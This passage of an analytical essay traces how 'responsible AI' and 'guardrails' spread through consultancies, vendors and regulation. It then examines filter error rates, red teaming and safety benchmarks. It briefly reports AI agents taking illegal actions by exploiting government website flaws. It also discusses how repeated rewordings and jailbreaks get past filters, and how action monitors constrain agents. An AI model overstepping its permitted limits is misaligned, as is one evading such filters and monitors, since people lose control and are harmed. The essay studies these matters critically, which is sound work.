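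In later work, Edelman argued that such structures can change what the law means in practice. A law sets a broad goal, such as equal opportunity, without specifying what an employer must do. Personnel managers and lawyers therefore devise procedures that look like a reasonable response, and other employers copy them. After some years, nearly every respectable employer has a grievance procedure. A judge deciding whether an employer acted reasonably may then compare it with the others and accept the procedure as evidence of compliance, without examining whether complaints ever succeed. Edelman called this the endogeneity of law, because the law's content comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

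Edelman's account goes further than Meyer and Rowan's, in which a decoupled organisation has to fear inspection. In Edelman's account, the organisation may pass an inspection because inspectors have come to treat the structure itself as the standard. For example, a customer might sue the invented bank over bad advice from its chatbot. The bank's lawyers would show that it had a responsible AI committee, a written policy and filters from a well-known vendor, just as its competitors did. If the court treated these as reasonable care, other banks would learn that they needed a committee, whether or not it did anything.

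Judges can have sensible reasons for reasoning this way. A procedure that most competent employers use may well be a good one, so its existence is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Courts also have limited time, and it is much easier to establish that a committee exists than that it prevents harm. Edelman's argument is strongest where judges check only that the committee exists, and weaker where they ask for its records and find that it has never rejected anything. Symbolic structures can also begin to change what an organisation does, as Edelman herself found, when the people hired to fill them take their jobs seriously.

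### Will the forms last or fade?

In both institutional theory and management-fashion theory, managers adopt an idea partly because others believe in it, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. The rapid spread of a word like "guardrails" is therefore no evidence for one theory over the other. Their predictions differ once an idea is widely adopted. Institutional theory predicts that it will last, because an organisation without it would look negligent, whereas fashion theory predicts that it will fade, because an organisation that still relied on it would look out of date.

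Aksom tries to reconcile them by separating talk from use. On this view, most new management ideas disappear before many people have heard of them. A few attract heavy media coverage and spread widely. Talk about these ideas fades as a fashion does, but organisations keep using them as routines, and the practice becomes an institution. Aksom's examples include the balanced scorecard, which tracks a company's performance with non-financial as well as financial measures. Business writers are less excited about it than they were in the 2000s, but according to Aksom many companies now take it for granted.

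Czarniawska and Panozzo (2008), in *Trends and Fashions in Management Studies*, combine the theories more loosely. They describe fashion as a field of experiment where organisations try out new practices, some of which later become institutions. Aksom makes the stronger claim that once an idea has both wide coverage and high adoption, it can only become an institution.

Aksom's rule seems too strong. Quality circles had both, yet most of the large companies that adopted them soon gave them up. Aksom could reply that circles never became truly routine, but then no one could tell in advance which popular techniques would last. Aksom also derives the rule mostly from institutional theory rather than data, and the examples are not always consistent. The article describes activity-based costing, a method of assigning overheads to products, both as a standard element of most modern organisations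 and as a technique with low adoption despite great interest. The history of quality circles better fits the 2015 argument by Abrahamson and colleagues, whom Aksom criticises, that a technique's future is most uncertain after its boom.

Still, researchers could use the distinction between talk and use to test the theories on AI. Suppose that in 2030 the business press hardly mentions responsible AI. If banks still had someone who reviewed new uses of AI, and new banks routinely appointed such a person without announcing it, that would favour institutional theory. If banks had dissolved their review teams and stopped paying for filters at about the time consultants began promoting something else, that would favour fashion theory. Researchers would need staffing records, budgets and system logs to tell these outcomes apart.

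If a law still required the review, its survival would show that coercion works, but not whether banks would have kept the review by choice. If banks dropped filters because better-aligned models had made them unnecessary, that would be ordinary technical progress, and neither theory would be needed to explain it. Institutional theory is also compatible with a disappointing outcome in which every bank keeps a responsible AI officer but none of these officers can stop a launch.

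## Who carried the words into business, and what were they selling?

Consultancies and large technology companies brought "responsible AI" into business in the late 2010s. "Guardrails" followed in 2023, mostly as the name of a kind of software. Nearly everyone who promoted either term had something to sell and tended to define the term to cover it.

### Why "responsible" rather than "ethical"?

Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a history of the field written for a British research programme, date the label "responsible AI" to 2017. AI companies and consulting firms used it for research into making AI products meet public expectations on matters such as fairness and privacy. The word "responsible" was already in use in the early 2010s, when European scholars and policymakers promoted "responsible research and innovation", the idea that researchers should consider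 a technology's effects on society while developing it.

The companies could also have used "AI ethics", which academics were already using. The number of academic articles with both "AI" and "ethics" in their titles rose from ten in 2015 to 342 in 2020. Tollon and Vallor suggest that companies preferred "responsible" because it already sounds like praise and implies that a company can succeed by following the right process with the right tools, such as checklists and impact assessments. "Ethics" raises open questions about justice and the good life, and a company that takes them seriously may need philosophers or social scientists. This is a conjecture about motive, but it fits the early sales material, and a consultancy can reuse a checklist across clients much more easily than an argument about justice.

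The accounting and consulting firm PwC was among the first to pitch responsible AI to business. Its brochure *Accelerating innovation* (2017) is aimed at company boards, which it describes as wary of approving AI projects. In PwC's own survey, 67 per cent of chief executives expected AI and automation to harm trust in their industry over the next five years. PwC's remedy, which it called the essence of responsible AI, was for companies to be open about how they use AI and which decisions it makes. The stated aim was to speed up innovation by giving boards "assurance". Accounting firms sell assurance as a service, in which an independent expert examines something and vouches for it. If lack of trust is holding AI back, companies have a reason to buy that service from a firm like PwC.

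PwC's brochure also recommended practical controls, including hard limits such as a maximum transaction value for a trading algorithm. For chatbots, it proposed a "behaviour inhibitor" that would override the main program when a reply risked breaking a regulation or using inappropriate language. An engineer today would call that a guardrail. PwC, which was selling responsible AI, recommended the practice years before vendors made the word "guardrail" popular.

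Accenture, another large consultancy, treated "responsible AI" almost as a brand. When it joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition that several technology companies formed in 2016, its chief technology officer spoke of "what we call Responsible AI", according to CenterWatch's *Accenture joins Partnership on AI*. In December 2018, the blog of an AI trade conference published Accenture's *Responsible AI* under a headline that paired responsibility with opportunity.

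The following October, Accenture's chief research scientist gave a talk at another trade event. *A Practical Framework and Approach to Responsible AI* (Liongosari, 2019), the slides for the talk, opens with Spider-Man's uncle on great power and great responsibility. News headlines follow, including "Is your software racist?" and one about an algorithm that cut people's health care. The talk fits the pattern Abrahamson described, presenting a dangerous gap and then its remedy, in this case the practical framework named in the title. But the headlines were real, and by 2019 researchers had documented serious bias in commercial facial recognition, so a manager in the audience had good reason to worry, whatever Accenture hoped to sell.

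PwC published a toolkit in July 2019. Modern Diplomacy's *Leaders need to take responsibility for — and action on — responsible AI practices* (2019) reported that PwC put AI's economic potential at $15.7 trillion and argued that the world would realise it only if organisations adopted responsible practices throughout, before developing anything. PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the same year, begins "Everyone's talking about responsible AI" and offers to turn the talk into action. In two years PwC had gone from explaining the phrase to presenting it as widely used. The opening line is poor evidence of how many people were talking about responsible AI, because it is also a good way to make readers feel left behind.

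### From principles to services

Technology companies were publishing principles at the same time. OpenAI issued its charter and Google issued its AI principles in 2018. Microsoft followed in 2019 with six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 80 guides to AI ethics were public by mid-2019.

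These companies were selling AI itself to businesses and consumers while trying to show governments that they could regulate themselves. Their definitions suited both purposes. Microsoft's six principles describe qualities that a product or its maker can have, so the company can respond to almost any criticism by improving the product. A principle that ruled out whole products would be commercially awkward. Google adopted one, a promise not to develop AI weapons, and dropped it in February 2025.

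The published principles gave consultants another service to sell, because a company that had announced its values now had to act on them. *Responsible AI*, written for Accenture by Eitel-Porter, Corcoran and Connolly, reported that many organisations had defined principles but found them hard to put into practice. It offered clients 25 questions for comparing their people, processes and technology with those of their peers. This kind of benchmark makes the imitation that DiMaggio and Powell described much easier. It also measures responsible AI relative to other companies, so a client in the bottom half has a reason to buy more help even if the companies in the top half are doing little of value.

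Consultancies also promoted responsible AI through surveys. Accenture surveyed companies and reported that 77 per cent treated future AI regulation as a priority and that over 80 per cent planned to invest more in responsible AI. It argued that companies whose systems were ready for regulation would gain an advantage by moving first. Such a survey makes responsible AI look like something most competitors are about to buy, though it doesn't show whether they later bought it.

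McKinsey runs a yearly survey with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which published the results in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The survey rates each organisation's "maturity" in responsible AI on a four-level scale, where level four means that comprehensive practices are fully in operation. The average was 2.3 in 2025, up from 2 the year before. Most companies will fall short of the top level on a scale like this, and McKinsey advises companies on how to move up it. The survey also shows the size of the market. Among organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41 per cent expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle, up from 51 per cent. Consultants and business schools can offer to fill those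 gaps, though the respondents may well have been right that they exist.

In *Easy to read, easier to write*, Mackenzie, Radeljić and Heslinga (2025) examined the references in recent consultancy reports on the use of AI in business, policymaking and strategy. They credited the reports with being quick to appear, easy to obtain and focused on clients' problems, but often found the evidence unsatisfactory. Some reports relied on other consultancy reports or on surveys with undisclosed methods, and some had poor or missing references. When one firm's report cites another firm's survey, a manager who reads both may think that two sources agree. Zbaracki found that success stories about total quality management circulated in a similar way. The review covers consultancy writing about AI in general, so its criticisms may not apply equally to every report on responsible AI.

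### A magazine panel and a certificate

Business schools and their magazines helped make responsible AI a normal part of management. *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consultancy BCG convened a panel of experts and asked them to respond to statements about it. One statement, covered in the *Review*'s *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, was that a company should manage responsible AI from one specific function. Half of the 12 panellists agreed, and 11 gave answers that combined central and local management. The article recommends a central team with staff from several departments.

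The statement presupposed that a company would manage responsible AI, and left open only where on the organisation chart to put it. Several panellists, including the head of responsible AI at the clothing company H&M, already had jobs of this kind, so they knew the work well but also had an interest in its importance. One panellist wrote that "RAI is governance", a definition that places it within the expertise of the magazine's readers, who are managers. BCG, which advises companies on how to organise themselves, gained a topic to advise them on. Still, the article goes beyond promotion. It warns that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility but no authority, and it includes a panellist who strongly opposed centralisation because a single system of control can be a poor fit for complex projects.

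The most tangible product is a certificate. In December 2023 two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. ISO does not issue certificates, so a company that wants one hires a separate certification body, whose auditors read its documents, interview its staff and return periodically to check that the system is still running. Standards bodies can earn money by selling the text, consultants by preparing the company for its audit, and the certification body by carrying out the audit. The company can then show the certificate to customers who have no time to inspect its AI.

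For this to work, the standard has to define good conduct in terms an auditor can check at a hospital as well as at a software company. A management system makes this possible because every organisation can document who assesses a risk and when. The hypothetical bank could be certified for how it assesses and reviews its AI while its chatbot still gave bad advice about savings accounts. But an outsider would at least have looked at the bank's records, whereas a press office can publish a set of principles without any such check.

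In the survey for Stanford HAI, 36 per cent of respondents said that ISO/IEC 42001 had influenced their decisions on responsible AI in 2025. The survey had not asked about the standard before, so the figure shows no trend. "Influenced" could also describe both a company that paid for a full audit and one where a manager had read a summary of the standard.

### How a road barrier became a product

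"Guardrail" is an attractive metaphor for someone selling AI because it suggests that a company can move fast and still be safe. A guardrail on a road stops a car that has already left its lane, but it doesn't steer the car or slow down anyone who drives well. Sellers could accurately call many of the same controls "brakes," but that word would probably appeal less to buyers.

"Guardrails" was a familiar word in politics and law before it became the name of AI software. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt used it for the unwritten norms that keep politicians from abusing their powers. Lawyers use it loosely for limits on what someone may do. So managers who heard about AI guardrails in 2023 already had a general idea of what the word meant, and this older usage may partly explain why businesses later used it so broadly.

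ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and many companies soon wanted to build on similar models. In April 2023 the chip maker NVIDIA released a developer toolkit called NeMo Guardrails. Guardrails AI, an open-source package with a similar purpose, appeared the same year, and in November Amazon previewed guardrails for Bedrock, its service for renting models. The makers of these products used "guardrails" narrowly because their customers, software developers, need to know exactly what a tool will block. NVIDIA gives its toolkit away, but it earns most of its money from chips and benefits whenever a worried company decides that it can safely run a language model. Amazon charges for the filtering as well as for the models.

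The word "guardrail" soon covered products that had other names. OpenAI called its filter for harmful text Moderation, but McKinsey includes it in an explainer on AI guardrails, along with a similar tool from Microsoft. Websites had already filtered offensive posts for many years. "Guardrail" let people without technical training picture what such a filter does, which must have helped when a developer had to ask a finance director for money.

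McKinsey's explainer on guardrails, which cites articles from 2024, begins with highway barriers. McKinsey advises executives to do much more than install a filter. It recommends that they bring together a team that includes lawyers, define measures of content quality, and train a new generation of staff who answer for what the models do. McKinsey argues that guardrails can attract talented employees and give a company a competitive advantage. A narrower definition of guardrails would have left a consultancy with little to do once the software was running. On the same page, McKinsey invites readers to contact its senior experts and recommends Iguazio, a software platform it owns.

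McKinsey warns that highway barriers don't prevent every death and that AI guardrails can't guarantee safety. The warning is accurate and also commercially useful, since McKinsey also recommends monitoring software, testing and "trust frameworks" alongside guardrails. IBM's explainer counts governance as a guardrail, and IBM sells AI governance software. Forrester, which sells research and advice to executives, uses its *Responsible AI* page to advertise its own framework, AEGIS, as the guardrails that chief information security officers need. These guardrails are written guidance for customers.

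By November 2026 the word "guardrails" had reached business-school teaching for executives. *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails*, from MIT Sloan, presents research by one of the school's centres, which interviewed 48 leaders at 28 organisations. The school sells degrees and executive courses, and its readers don't need to write code to learn about supplier governance, which is one of the four areas. The others are architecture compliance, innovation management and workforce enablement. These guardrails are largely ordinary management controls, since the main dangers are duplicated investments, applications that don't scale, and unexpected costs and risks. Some of the advice is close to what engineers mean by the word, such as recording what AI agents do and restricting what they can access.

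Abrahamson's list of fashion setters includes no software vendors. AI vendors both make the technique and promote it, and they publish much of what managers read about it. Gamwell and Surles, in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite research in which Silicon Valley leaders and business journalists have taken on a role like that of the older fashion setters. They think business leaders are now more likely to encounter a theory of corporate culture in a technology executive's writing than in anthropological research. These executives are among the most influential promoters of the AI vocabulary, so a theory of management fashion should include them.

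### Did the talk rise?

Talk about AI in general has certainly spread in business. The number of sentences about AI on companies' earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors, rose more than fivefold in the year after ChatGPT's release, according to the San Francisco Fed's *AI Optimism and Uncertainty*. Butters (2025), of the data company FactSet, found "AI" on 287 calls by companies in the S&P 500 index between mid-June and early September 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 79. That December, Estrada (2025) reported that AI had become the leading term of the year on such calls while mentions of "uncertainty" had faded, which suggests that the words executives favour can change quickly.

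A longer and more careful series comes from the annual reports that American public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports for AI-related keywords. Of the 385 matches they checked by hand, only two were not about AI. The table shows their results alongside a count from Stanford HAI of papers on responsible AI at six leading academic conferences.

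| Year | Annual reports that mention AI, from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Responsible AI papers, from Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13.0% | 489 |
| 2021 | 17.1% | 644 |
| 2022 | 18.9% | 696 |
| 2023 | 34.9% | 992 |
| 2024 | 50.6% | 1,278 |

Both columns rise steeply, but neither measures how often companies use the safety vocabulary. The filings series counts AI of any kind, and the conference series counts research papers. The number of papers reached 1,521 in 2025, more than four times the 2019 figure, partly because researchers were publishing more about AI in general. At the four general conferences, responsible AI has stayed at about 8 per cent of all papers since 2019, apart from some movement at one of them.

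Between 2020 and 2024, companies did become more likely to mention AI in their filings as a risk than as part of their business. The share that mentioned it among their risk factors rose from about 4 per cent to 43 per cent, while the share that mentioned it in the description of their business rose from 12 per cent to nearly 25 per cent. In another study, cited in Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*, the number of S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI bias in their filings rose from 70 to 146 in one year.

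This increase probably has more to do with legal risk than with fashion. Companies must disclose their most significant risks, and the SEC had repeatedly warned them about misleading statements on AI. Investors can sue over an omission, and adding a paragraph about risk takes little effort. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many of the disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing about the risk, as one might expect if their main purpose was legal protection.

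The closest thing to a count of the word "guardrails" comes from Intelligize, which sells access to a database of SEC filings. For *AI Guardrails Are the New Black*, Hunter (2026) searched the database in September 2026 and found 26 instances of the word within seven words of "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the previous 90 days. Hunter jokes that at this pace the word may soon join "synergy" as classic business jargon.

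A single count can't show how fast use of the phrase is changing, and even two might mislead. If companies used it independently and at a steady rate averaging 26 per window, chance alone would often produce counts anywhere from about 16 to 36, so an earlier count of 20 would not establish growth. The season also affects the count, because most American companies file their annual reports in the first months of the year, and the July-to-September window catches mainly shorter quarterly reports. A company that repeats a sentence in several filings is counted each time. The search also doesn't distinguish between a bank describing its guardrails and a drug developer warning of harm if its guardrails fail.

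Hunter's search found only 26 instances of "guardrails". About half of roughly 7,000 annual reports for 2024 mentioned AI, or some 3,500 companies. Even if each instance came from a different company, they would amount to less than 1 per cent of that group. The comparison is rough because it mixes kinds of filing and years, but it gives little support to Hunter's remark that the term is as present in filings as it is in the zeitgeist. "Guardrails" may be far more common in sales material and conference talks than in documents for which a company can be sued.

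Researchers could settle much of this with fairly little work. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have publicly released their search tool, which accepts any keyword. Someone could count the annual reports that use "guardrails" or "responsible AI" in each year since 2020 and divide by the number that mention AI at all. If that share rose sharply, half of fashion theory's first prediction would hold. The other half is that the words spread faster than the practices, which word counts can't show. Existing evidence shows that talk about AI and its risks has risen steeply. "Guardrails" must have risen from a low base as an AI term, since the main products with that name date from 2023, but nobody can yet tell whether it or "responsible AI" has grown faster than talk about AI in general.

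### Sellers, regulators and other promoters

The second prediction, that sellers would do much of the promoting, fits the record far better. PwC and Accenture were early promoters of "responsible AI", and software companies put "guardrails" on their products. Both groups warned managers of a danger and offered to reduce it. They may have been right about the danger. The AI Incident Database, an open record of harms and near-harms involving AI, added 233 cases in 2024 and 362 in 2025, although wider use of AI and closer attention from journalists may explain some of the rise.

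Sellers also want their material to be found, so a history built from public documents will tend to exaggerate their part. Academics had described many of the problems before the consultancies named a solution, and other people were using similar language for their own reasons. An expert group advising the European Commission promoted "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and charities such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London used "responsible AI" to argue for the interests of people affected by AI.

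Law is the more serious rival explanation. Timing counts against it as the origin of "responsible AI", because PwC was using the phrase in 2017, seven years before the European Union adopted its AI Act. But PwC's brochure from that year already mentions the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as one of the pressures on companies. By 2025, 60 per cent of respondents in the survey for Stanford HAI said that regulation influenced their responsible AI decisions, 43 per cent named the AI Act, and only 12 per cent reported no regulatory influence.

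Regulation and salesmanship also reinforced each other. Accenture's promise of "regulation-ready" AI depends on customers expecting rules, and an auditor can sell more certificates when managers fear an inspection. "Responsible AI" seems to have started much like a fashion and then gained support from the law. "Guardrails" has a weaker legal connection so far, because the companies that made it popular were selling an optional tool.

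## What meaning is lost as the words spread?

The AI term "guardrail" has widened in meaning since software companies popularised it in 2023, as fashion theory predicts. A broad word can still be informative, so the widening isn't necessarily a loss. A better test of loss is whether someone who reads a definition could find the guardrail it describes and check that it works.

### Five questions about a guardrail

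To do that, the reader would need to know who must act, what the guardrail prevents, where the check takes place, how often it fails and what happens when it does. The table compares five documents on these points. The engineering document, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), defines a guardrail system as a pair of modules, one before the model and one after it. IBM's page comes from a vendor and McKinsey's explainer from a consultancy. The other two documents represent policy. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) offers organisations a scheme for governing AI, and *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (2026) is an opinion article by two New York University professors, Dhar and Sedoc, about regulation.

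| Document | Who must act | What it prevents | Where the check sits | How often it fails | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* | Software modules | Dangerous requests, harmful or biased answers | Before and after the model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Krantz and Jonker (IBM) | The business, in general terms | A long list, from leaked data to misinformation | Data, model, application and infrastructure | Not stated, but stricter settings catch more and over-flag more | Not stated |
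| McKinsey | Mixed teams and a human reviewer | Toxic, false, non-compliant or off-purpose content | Mostly on the output | Not stated, but no guarantee of safety | Human review, but only of flagged or ambiguous cases |
| *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* | The organisation | Whatever the organisation decides is unacceptable | The whole life cycle | Not stated | Staff adjust the guardrails after studying logs and incidents |
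| Dhar and Sedoc | Legislators and companies | Foreseeable harms | Around each use | Not stated, but some uses might require disclosure of how much answers vary | Not stated |

It also becomes much less clear where the check is. An engineer could open the software described in the first row and find the two modules, but a guardrail that covers a whole life cycle is hard to find and harder to test. Some definitions even include methods that engineers contrast with guardrails. *AI guardrails*, a page by the consultancy Thoughtworks, includes reinforcement learning, and Krantz and Jonker include fine-tuning, another kind of further training. Both methods change the model itself. A bank told that a chatbot "has guardrails" therefore can't tell whether the supplier trained the model, added filters or did both.

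The broader documents also add things that the engineering definition, which mentions only software, leaves out. Someone has to be responsible for a filter, and McKinsey at least asks for lawyers and a human reviewer. *The SMART+ Framework* is the only one of the five that provides for learning from the guardrail's mistakes. But a definition can be too broad. In McGill University's *Guardrails can help ensure safe, fair and transparent AI* (2025), a lecturer defines guardrails as the "systems, norms and checks" that keep the use of AI safe, fair and transparent, which could describe most of what a company's managers do.

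None of the five gives a failure rate. This is partly reasonable, because no single number fits every filter, and engineers usually report error rates with test results rather than in definitions. The definition in *AI Safety Landscape* doesn't warn of errors either, so business writers didn't remove a number that engineers had put there. But *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), an engineering survey, does warn that a guardrail that uses a language model to classify messages "lacks guaranteed reliability". McKinsey tells executives that most guardrails are "fully deterministic", which means the same input always gives the same output. An executive could easily mistake this for reliability, but a deterministic filter that misses a harmful message will miss it every time. Burt and colleagues give more useful advice when they suggest asking the technical team what evidence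 shows that the guardrails work and what happens when they fail.

### What a missing failure rate hides

In this invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

- The filter catches 950 of the harmful messages and lets 50 through.
- It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless messages, which is 9,990.
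- It therefore raises 10,940 flags, and only 950 of them, or about 9 per cent, are right.

Most of the flags are wrong because harmless messages are much more common than harmful ones. If the vendor had tested the same filter on 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, it would have raised 475 correct flags and five wrong ones. The vendor could then truthfully advertise that 99 per cent of the filter's flags were right.

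Overall accuracy is even less informative. The filter classifies about 99 per cent of the day's messages correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

The flags also take time to review. At one minute each, a day's flags would take about 182 hours, which would require 23 people working eight-hour shifts. A company that promised human review without knowing the false-alarm rate might hire only two people.

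If the company made the filter less sensitive, it might wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of harmless messages but catch only 80 per cent of harmful ones. False alarms would fall from 9,990 to 999, while the harmful messages that got through would rise from 50 to 200. That might be sensible if the filter screens for swear words but reckless if it screens for instructions on making a poison, because each missed message could do much more harm.

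A buyer therefore needs the two error rates and an estimate of how common harmful messages are in the buyer's own traffic. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend a similar correction for model tests. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. In the first example, 5 per cent of 0.1 per cent gives the same 50 messages in a million. This figure covers only the misses and weights them all equally.

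It also assumes that people don't keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried 20 wordings of a request would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from refusals and a filter may recognise the topic however the attacker words it. Even so, a rate measured on ordinary customers may be badly wrong for a determined attacker.

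### From a model's goals to its uses

Alignment concerns a model's goals. Engineers use "guardrails" to mean checks on a model's outputs, while many policy writers now use the word for rules about how the model is used. Regulators can observe uses much more easily than goals, but a rule about use may not address the cause of bad behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats guardrails as a second layer on top of a model's internal safety mechanisms, whereas Dhar and Sedoc present guardrails on use as the solution to the alignment problem.

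Dhar and Sedoc begin their argument with their experience of building DBOT, a system of several AI agents that imitates the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran values companies. Damodaran gives the same answer if asked to value a company twice in a day with no new information, but DBOT often doesn't. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7 per cent of the average, and Dhar and Sedoc could not eliminate the variation despite considerable effort. New models also behave unexpectedly. One that OpenAI had made less eager to please gave gloomier assessments of financial markets.

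They conclude that nobody can get hard guarantees from the technology, so lawmakers should decide what each use requires. Wide variation may be welcome in a tool that designs houses but unacceptable in one that gives mental-health advice. An AI companion might need age checks, limits on the relationship and a way to detect users at risk. They take finance as their model, where regulators fined many brokers in the 1990s and firms set up compliance departments to prevent foreseeable harm.

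Much of this is sensible. A regulator can check whether an app verifies ages without understanding how the model works. The demand that some applications disclose their variation is also the closest thing in the table to a failure rate.

But variation is different from misalignment, since a model that deceived its users in the same way every time would show no variation. DBOT's valuations could also all agree and all be wrong. Disclosing the variation would help a user decide how far to trust a single answer, but it would not reveal what goal the system was pursuing.

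Dhar and Sedoc's opening example also poses a problem for their argument. In October 2026, they write, Anthropic reported that some of its agents had taken illegal actions that exploited flaws in government websites. The law already prohibited those actions, so another rule would help only if it led someone to change the agents' behaviour. Fines would give Anthropic a strong reason to do that, as Dhar and Sedoc could reply, but Anthropic would still have to train the agents differently, which is alignment work, or block their actions. Fines changed brokers' behaviour partly because the brokers themselves disliked being fined, whereas a fine on Anthropic would not directly deter its agents.

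Blocking actions has some promise. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of harmful actions if it can see and stop every action before it happens. They therefore favour controlling what an agent does over judging the text that requests it. However, someone has to specify the harmful actions. An agent that exploits an unknown flaw in a website may send what looks like an ordinary request, and Dhar and Sedoc themselves say that new and unforeseen uses of AI are appearing very quickly. Rules on use can reduce the damage from a misaligned model, but they don't solve alignment in the engineers' sense.

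### Red teaming

Consultants and policy writers aren't the only people who have loosened the vocabulary. AI researchers and developers did much the same with "red teaming".

The American military used the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled Soviet behaviour, and computer-security specialists later adopted it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes the original practice as a critical-thinking exercise that tests whether a proposed solution is suitable and robust, and criticises AI red teaming for concentrating on technical weaknesses in models. The term's meaning has narrowed in this respect. A traditional red team might ask whether a bank should let a chatbot discuss savings at all, whereas an AI red team would probably try to make the chatbot produce something forbidden.

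Within testing, however, the term now covers very different activities. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, along with 104 research papers. In some exercises, members of the public or paid online workers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two others lasted six or seven months. Some of the work that developers called red teaming was open-ended exploration of what a model could do. Developers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the six cases, and often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had fixed it. None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model, although OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after its own safety tests.

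The American government used the term loosely as well. A 2023 executive order mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Feffer and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't specify who should take part, with what resources, or what should happen to the results. They argue that offering red teaming as an answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater". Outsiders could learn little from the name, but the practice was useful. In all six cases, it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

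Later work suggests that the meaning still hasn't settled. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes the "overly broad sense" of AI red teaming. Developers now routinely use one model to write the attacks and another to judge whether they worked, which makes red teaming hard to distinguish from an automated benchmark. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) gathered 228 works on AI red teaming, of which 190 described automated methods. A red team evidently no longer needs many people, though automated methods may be overrepresented in this sample because the researchers searched for "automated red-teaming" by name.

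Some of these works include the full instructions to the attackers, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others don't describe them. The omission matters because the results can depend heavily on the team's membership, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company that says "we red-teamed the chatbot" may have run an automated script for an afternoon or had specialists work for half a year. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a team's failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low.

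### Safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. The score may not measure what its name suggests, even though it looks more precise than a phrase like "red-teamed". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety scores measured anything beyond general ability. They combined 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, choosing the weights that best captured the differences between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on that score and on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

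Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, a test of conversation that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences. A developer could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". On other benchmarks, more capable models tended to be worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) and much more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

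When a property is closely linked with capability, a higher score on it doesn't prove that the developer did special safety work. The property can still be useful. A bank's customers, for example, benefit from true answers whether the developer got them through special safety work or by building a bigger model.

The models in that study are now old, and later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found that this tendency had little relation to general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and among the most prone to such behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also very capable but much less prone to it.

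The link can depend on how researchers calculate the score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. Its main score correlated at 0.76 with a common test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would also beat five of the 21 models on the main score.

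Benchmarks that share a label may give different results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

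Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks and scored the answers to each one's prompts by all five scoring methods. Under ForbiddenQuestions' own method, 97 per cent of the answers to its prompts counted as unsafe. Under another benchmark's method, only about 12 per cent of the same answers did, because that method required specific harmful detail, while the original counted almost any answer as unsafe. A company that reported either number without the method would tell customers very little.

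The safest and least safe of the 13 models mostly kept their ranks whichever benchmark Khan and Hadfield-Menell used, but one in the middle moved nine places. Such scores can still help a buyer avoid a very unsafe model, but they are a poor way to choose between two similar ones.

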